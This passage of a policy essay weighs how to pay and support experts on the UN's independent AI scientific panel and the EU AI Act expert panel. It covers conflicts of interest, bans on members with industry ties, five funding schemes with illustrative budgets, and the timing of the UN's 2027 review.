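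Every expert in that experiment was paid, so it didn't measure the effect of pay. The scores differed because the experts thought they were working for clients who wanted different answers. Court work is also more adversarial than writing a UN report, which probably strengthens experts' loyalty to one side.

None of these studies measures the effect of a fee from the advisory body itself. The FDA generally pays outside committee members for their time whether or not they have industry ties, so Pham-Kanter's comparison can't show the effect of that payment. A direct test would compare paid and unpaid members doing the same work for the same body. The EU panel may eventually allow such a comparison, but only a rough one, because the Commission will choose who gets the paid tasks.

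### Should a panel exclude people with industry ties?

The evidence on ties leads some critics to a stricter proposal than disclosure:

1. Experts with a financial interest tend to favour it, often without noticing.
2. Disclosure warns readers about the bias but does not remove it.
3. So a panel should not appoint experts who have such an interest.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, made this argument about the EU panel before the Commission chose its members. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) objected to the law's promise to "actively manage" conflicts of interest and urged the Commission to eliminate them. It cited a recent European court case over a medicine as a warning that companies could overturn decisions if the experts were not objectively impartial. This concern applies more to the EU than to the UN,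 because the EU panel helps to enforce a law and the UN Panel cannot make decisions that a company could challenge.

The European Commission requires panel experts to be independent of AI providers, and its definition of a provider can cover public bodies as well as companies. An expert from a public laboratory that releases its own language model might therefore not qualify as independent.

Before governments settled the UN Panel's terms, Morse and colleagues at Oxford proposed something similar for it. Their proposal would have barred current employees of governments and companies from the committee drafting the main report, along with consultants who earned significant sums from either, but allowed former employees to join. Allowing former employees seems too generous for AI, because someone who left a company last month may still own shares worth more than her old salary.

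One objection to a ban is that it removes the people who know the systems best. Morse and colleagues accept that industry professionals have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks", so they proposed other ways for them to contribute. Each working group of 15 to 20 experts could have included up to three with industry ties, and a separate industry council would have met the drafting committee at least three times a year. ICCL would similarly let experts with conflicts of interest join the EU's advisory forum if the Commission could not find enough experts without conflicts.

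How much a panel loses this way depends on what insiders are free to share. A company researcher may know about an unpublished test that went badly, but her contract probably forbids her to mention it, and the UN Panel is supposed to review existing research anyway. She can help the panel judge which published claims to trust. The panel needed that help with its preliminary report, since Tucker and colleagues found that the report's claims about capabilities relied heavily on evidence from developers. She can explain how a company produces its benchmark scores, but she also has the most to lose from calling them misleading.

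Separating advice from drafting looks like a fair compromise for most subjects, but it would hurt geographic balance. Only three or four members of the UN Panel work mainly in Africa. The Oxford rule would exclude Tadesse, who works for Microsoft in Nairobi, and probably Awa Bousso Dramé, who runs her own company and may be the fourth. Vukosi Marivate could also face questions, because he co-founded an AI company and holds a university chair named after Absa, a South African bank. Where public research budgets are small, a strict rule may exclude a larger share of the available experts.

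Finding independent replacements may be harder than ICCL suggested. In its letter, ICCL quoted an American official who said that truly neutral academic experts were becoming rare in many fields. It then assured the Commission that the Commission would have no difficulty finding excellent and impartial ones, because European governments fund leading academics. But a professor can hold public and company grants at the same time, so public funding doesn't rule out ties to industry.

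Pay also matters more when a body excludes company employees and consultants. If the body also bans fees, it is left mostly with people who have secure university salaries. The UN first paid its drug control experts for much the same reason.

### Terms that protect a paid expert

The clearest evidence that the terms of payment matter comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, in western India. Industrial plants there had to commission the audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of about half of 473 plants. Those plants got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Inspectors repeated some of their measurements, and in the second year these auditors could also earn more for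 accuracy.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard. They were paid under both systems, but the new one changed who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work. Because the experiment changed all of these at once, it can't show how much each contributed. A scientific panel's work also can't be checked the way a second smoke reading checks an auditor's, because no measurement can show whether a paragraph on AI risk is too mild.

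Still, several of the same protections would suit a panel. With a flat rate, nobody earns more for reaching a conclusion the payer likes. The EU panel's fees for individual tasks are harder to defend for this reason, though the Commission could reduce the problem by rotating tasks or assigning them by lot among members with the right expertise.

A fixed term protects members from losing the fee after an unwelcome finding. Members of the UN Panel already serve three-year terms. But if they can serve again, they may want to please whoever draws up the next list. A single longer term would remove that incentive, but the panel would lose experienced people sooner.

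Every payer probably has some stake, because governments want their own AI industries to succeed and UN offices want mandates. A realistic alternative is a payer that has a smaller stake than the experts' employers and cannot choose who gets the money. For example, a company could contribute to a common fund for fees without knowing which members it supported. But if it were the only large donor, every paid member would know where most of the money came from and might feel obliged to the company.

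Public disclosure has to cover a member's other financial interests as well as the fee. If the UN published a $4,000 honorarium but not the member's shares in an AI company, readers would learn about the less important interest. A useful declaration would list employers, grants, consulting income and shareholdings, with amounts in broad bands to protect some privacy, and would record when a member stepped aside. Stepping aside works well for a brief about one incident at one company but badly for an annual report on the whole of AI, because an employee of Google DeepMind would have to sit out most of the discussion.

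Full publication may also put some members at risk. In countries whose governments treat foreign grants as a sign of disloyalty, an expert who lists an American foundation could lose her job or worse. The UN could let such a member withhold a donor's name while publishing the amount and the type of donor, provided someone outside the secretariat had seen the full declaration.

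## What could a fair scheme of pay and support look like, and what would it cost?

Paying 40 experts a modest fee would cost very little by UN standards. At $500 a day for 40 days a year each, the total would be $800,000, or about 0.02% of the UN's regular budget for 2026. Deciding who should get the money is much harder, because an arrangement that suits a lecturer in Kampala may be useless to a freelancer and prohibited for a civil servant.

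### Five schemes

The least controversial scheme covers only members' expenses. It most helps members whose employers have no travel budget, provided they don't have to pay first. Under ordinary reimbursement, an expert buys the ticket and waits for the money, and a $4,000 trip is more than two months' salary for a lecturer who earns $22,000 a year. *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023), a report on designing an expert group for the EU's law on online platforms, says experts have asked the European Commission to make the bookings itself, as the EU's disease control agency already does. Direct booking also makes it harder for an expert to claim the same flight from both the UN and an employer. Almost every member could accept this support, but it doesn't pay for the weeks they spend drafting at home.

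An equal honorarium would give every member $20,000 a year at the rate above. This is easy to run because nobody has to prove need, but members could take the fee and stop contributing. The UN could pay in instalments as drafts arrive. The EU has a stronger remedy for its own panel, since the European Commission can dismiss members who can no longer contribute effectively and replace them from a reserve list. The resolution that created the UN Panel doesn't provide for dismissal or a reserve list.

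Cash would be the hardest kind of support for members to accept. Many governments restrict civil servants' outside earnings, and company contracts often do the same for employees, which could affect the members from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Someone who lives abroad on a visa tied to one employer may not be allowed to do paid work for anyone else.

Sanctions could also make it hard to pay some members, though nationality is a poor guide to which ones. Hoda Heidari, the Iranian member, works at Carnegie Mellon and presumably has an American bank account. Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member, works for Sberbank, which the United States and the EU sanctioned in 2022. Sanctions rules often exempt official UN business, but a bank may refuse the payment anyway.

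Paying only the members whose employers do not cover their time would halve the cost if half of all members qualified. The money would go to freelancers and to lecturers who get no leave for the work. Fewer members would run into legal obstacles, because civil servants and company employees whose employers release them would not qualify. The UN would need a letter from each employer stating how many days it releases. But a university that now releases a professor at no charge could stop once the UN offered to pay. If five universities did so, the bill would rise by $100,000, and the five professors would receive a fee instead of time off from their university duties.

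A buyout suits the lecturer, who needs time more than money, and it should avoid most of the problems with visas and outside income because the money goes to her university. The main work would be arranging a contract with each employer and fitting it to the teaching timetable. A head of department could also accept the money and leave her courses unchanged, so the UN might hold back half the payment until the university confirms who taught them. A buyout would not help Awa Bousso Dramé, who runs her own company, and few governments would want the UN to pay Microsoft for an employee's time.

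The fifth scheme leaves members unpaid but gives them paid research assistants or writers. Nearly everyone could accept this, including most civil servants. Some European expert groups already pay supporting consultants but not the experts, according to *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act*. The assistant may end up working on the member's own papers, or gradually become the real author of the chapter. The same report quotes Torbjörn Larsson, who studied EU expert groups, as saying that the person "holding the pen" has far more influence than most other committee members. An assistant who works for one member adds to that member's influence, while a central pool of writers adds to the influence of whoever hires the pool. Individual assistants therefore look better for balance, though they too would need to declare their interests.

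### The budget

For any scheme that pays for time, the calculation is simple:

yearly cost = members supported × days of work × daily rate

All the inputs in this table are illustrative. The $30,000 is a yearly sum for each member supported.

| Scheme | Inputs | Yearly cost | If the rate doubles | If the workload doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs only | 40 members × 2 trips × $4,000 | $320,000 | $640,000 | $640,000, with four trips |
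| Equal honorarium | 40 members × 40 days × $500 | $800,000 | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Pay for uncovered time | 20 members × 40 days × $500 | $400,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Buyouts | 20 members × $30,000 | $600,000 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Assistants | 20 members × $30,000 | $600,000 | $1.2 million | $600,000 to $1.2 million |

Travel would add $320,000 to each of the other four schemes. If both the rate and the workload doubled, the equal honorarium would cost $3.2 million.

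The workload could well exceed 40 days. Morse and colleagues proposed monthly meetings for the committee drafting the main report and fortnightly meetings for the working groups. Someone who sat on the committee and chaired a group would have had about 38 meetings a year. At half a day each, that is 19 days before any reading or drafting. The UN Panel's members held more than 60 online meetings for their preliminary report alone, though presumably nobody attended them all. The co-chairs also have to update the UN General Assembly up to twice a year, so 80 days is plausible for them.

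If the UN pays a daily rate, it bears that risk, because extra work raises its bill. If it pays a fixed $20,000 a year, the member bears the risk, and a doubled workload cuts their pay to $250 a day.

Pay on two company boards helps put $500 a day in context. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) reports that Axon, an American maker of Tasers and police cameras, paid members of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for every meeting they attended. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, reportedly pays six-figure salaries. No rate is documented yet for the EU panel, because its rules name no sum and the Commission appointed its members only on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

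| Documented rate | Per member per year | 40 members |
|---|---|---|
| UN honorarium for six bodies, set in 2002 | $1 | $40 |
| Ordinary UN honorarium in 1976, in today's money | About $6,000 | $240,000 |
| Axon's terms, with two meetings a year | $15,000 | $600,000 |
| European Commission's scientific committees in 2009, 40 days at €385 | €15,400 | €616,000 |
| Axon's terms, with monthly meetings | $65,000 | $2.6 million |
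| Meta's Oversight Board, at the lowest six-figure salary | $100,000 | $4 million |

The illustrative $20,000 is a little more than Axon would have paid for two meetings, and more than three times the UN's old honorarium for ordinary members. I expect governments would find $6,000 easier to approve. That is $150 a day, which is more than the lecturer's time is worth in local wages but only half of what the independent researcher gives up, so it would probably keep the lecturer but fail to recruit the researcher. Axon's fee per meeting would be a bad model because it pays people to attend meetings but not to write.

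The $30,000 for a buyout needs more correction. It would cover 40 days' work by someone who costs an employer $165,000 a year, so it is roughly right for a well-paid professor but exceeds the lecturer's whole salary. Hiring a replacement teacher for her would cost only $3,200. Nine such buyouts would cost $28,800, and the official who arranged the contracts might well cost more than that. Repaying universities' actual costs, which will vary, should be much cheaper than giving every university the same sum.

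### Equal pay or different pay?

The case for paying everyone the same is that they do the same work. If two people write a chapter together, it is hard to justify paying one of them less per day because she lives in Uganda. Equal pay also spares members from having to prove financial need.

But equal pay mostly goes to people who would serve without it. Between 26 and 28 of the 40 members work in developed countries, and they would receive $520,000 to $560,000 of the $800,000. The fee would add 10% to the salary of a professor on $200,000 who already has time off for the work. It would nearly double the lecturer's income, so she might be afraid of losing the fee. Letting the professor decline it would save some money, though people rarely decline a fee that their colleagues accept.

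Adjusting for local wages solves both of these problems. If everyone received 40 days' worth of their normal salary, each member's income would rise by the same 18%, which comes closer to compensating people for what they give up. But the professor would receive about $36,000 and the lecturer $4,000 for the same chapter, which a body set up partly to correct an imbalance between rich and poor countries could hardly defend. Local academic wages can also understate what people give up, since some lecturers could earn far more by working remotely for a foreign company.

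A buyout makes the same adjustment with less offence, because the UN repays a university's costs, which differ for the same reason hotel prices do, without deciding what the member is worth.

Paying only members from developing countries follows the practice of the IPCC's Trust Fund and directs money to the countries whose participation is weakest. The cost depends on how eligibility is defined. At $20,000 each, paying the 21 members with developing-country nationality would cost $420,000, a third of which would go to seven people who work in developed countries. Defining eligibility by workplace would reduce the cost to between $240,000 and $280,000. Paying only the seven to nine members whose institutions may be short of money would reduce it to between $140,000 and $180,000, but someone would have to decide which institutions qualify.

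Any rule that bases pay on a member's country also leaves out unsalaried experts in richer countries, such as a freelancer in Lisbon, and it could divide the members into paid and unpaid. An opponent of the report could then easily say that the UN had bought the votes of the poorer half.

Means-testing individuals is more accurate but possibly more humiliating. A senior scientist may prefer to go unpaid rather than show a UN official her payslip. *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* suggests the gentler method of paying the experts who ask. The UN would then have to decide whether to name everyone it paid. Critics of secret funding would want the names published, but colleagues would then know who had asked. If the UN published only totals, readers could not check whether a particular author received money.

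The UN could avoid means-testing by giving all 40 members the same entitlement. Each could claim up to $30,000 for teaching cover or an assistant, or a $20,000 fee if they had no employer. If nine members claimed the full $30,000 and three freelancers took the fee, the total would be $330,000, or $650,000 with travel. A member who claims teaching cover reveals less about their finances than one who claims a hardship payment. But every member might claim, since professors at rich universities also want assistants. Forty claims of $30,000 would cost $1.2 million, so the UN would need a ceiling on the total and a rule about who has priority, which would bring back some of the means-testing.

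### Who has proposed what?

Several groups raised the issue of funding when the UN consulted on the design of the Panel in early 2025. ECNL and Global Partners Digital, which work on civil society and digital rights, made the clearest case in *Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue* (2025). They argued that relying only on voluntary commitment makes diversity hard to achieve, because under-represented groups are less able to join or keep taking part. They asked for resources to support participation and for 50 to 100 members, which at $20,000 each would cost $1 million to $2 million.

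They would have barred companies from funding members directly, but would have let them offer a trust fund for independent experts nominated by the private sector. This seems an odd use for the fund, since such nominees are unlikely to be the people who most need help. Guterres has been less restrictive about industry. In remarks published by the Daily Tribune (2026), he urged governments, industry and civil society in February 2026 to contribute to the UN Panel's work, though this could mean contributing expertise rather than money.

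Members of the Global Digital Justice Forum, a group of civil society organisations, asked for financial support for equal participation, especially from under-resourced regions. They also asked for a funding mechanism that would keep donors from influencing the mandate or decisions. IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum's Submission to the UN Survey* lists Global Partners Digital among the five organisations that prepared it, so the two submissions are not fully independent evidence of demand.

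Researchers concentrated on where the money should come from. In *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference*, Dignum, Dignum and colleagues (2025) preferred fixed annual UN funding to variable contributions, and suggested a dedicated fund for AI governance. If states did contribute, these researchers wanted many small sums. Morse and colleagues wanted an organisation with its own resources, such as UNESCO or the UK's AI institute, to act as vice-chair of each working group, but did not propose pay for experts. Their arrangement would preserve knowledge when experts drop out, but would not give them a reason to stay.

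*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) recommends that developing countries set up their own funds for travel, local research and policy work, and suggests bonds as one source of money. Such funds would reduce dependence on rich donors. However, the governments with the fewest experts often have the least money, and a member paid by her own government would have to explain this new financial tie.

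These requests for "resources" or "financial support" could mean anything from a plane ticket to a salary. *How to design an AI ethics board* is more specific about pay, though it concerns company boards. It considers it reasonable for members to be unpaid, or reimbursed only for expenses, if the board is part-time or light-touch. A UN Panel seat is part-time but not light-touch.

People designing panels in other fields have asked for practical help more than for fees. Hughes, advising on the planned antimicrobial resistance panel, recommends support that lets participants build expertise over time. Nobody seems to have published a proposal to pay experts on the new chemicals panel, though capacity building is one of its functions.

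### The 2027 review

Governments will have an opportunity to change the UN Panel's terms during the UN General Assembly's 82nd session, which starts in September 2027. The Assembly will then review the whole Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments first decided to create the Panel. Under paragraph 12 of the Panel's founding resolution, the Assembly "may" take a decision on the terms as part of that review, but it does not have to.

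According to the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13*, data collection for the Secretary-General's progress report was due to start by 30 June 2026. Between September 2026 and September 2027, the president of the General Assembly is to appoint two diplomats to lead talks on how the high-level meeting will work. Supporters of pay for experts would do best to raise it during this period, because delegations rarely welcome a new budget item in the last week of a negotiation. The proposal will have to compete with other topics for attention. IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-Level Meeting on WSIS+20* reports that governments also want the review to examine how the compact fits with an older UN process on the information society.

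The timing suits the next members better than the current ones, whose terms end on 11 February 2029. The UN opened its first call for candidates less than five months before the appointments, so the next call will probably come in autumn 2028. A decision during the 82nd session would give the UN time to advertise the support, which it must do to attract people who would not otherwise apply.

No group of states seems to have taken a public position on paying the members, but governments' statements at the appointments in February 2026 give some hints. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that China urged the members to treat capacity building as a "core issue". That statement and the Group of 77's call for fair inclusion are both consistent with support for members from developing countries, but neither was about fees.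 The European governments that stressed independence would probably ask who was paying and on what terms, and the United States is unlikely to vote for a larger budget.

Some forms of support also need more agreement than others. An honorarium from the UN budget would need an exception to the UN's usual rule against fees, and the UN's advisory committee on budgets may be cautious. In December 2024 it recommended phasing in the money for carrying out the compact, according to Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count*, and the office that supports the Panel had secured only a handful of posts. Under the present terms, voluntary contributions could pay for travel, assistants and probably buyouts. The UN could therefore try these with current members before the review, then show governments what they cost and how many members used them.

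If the Assembly reopens the terms to add an honorarium, any government can revive the dispute over nominations or ask for a say over the text in return for the money.
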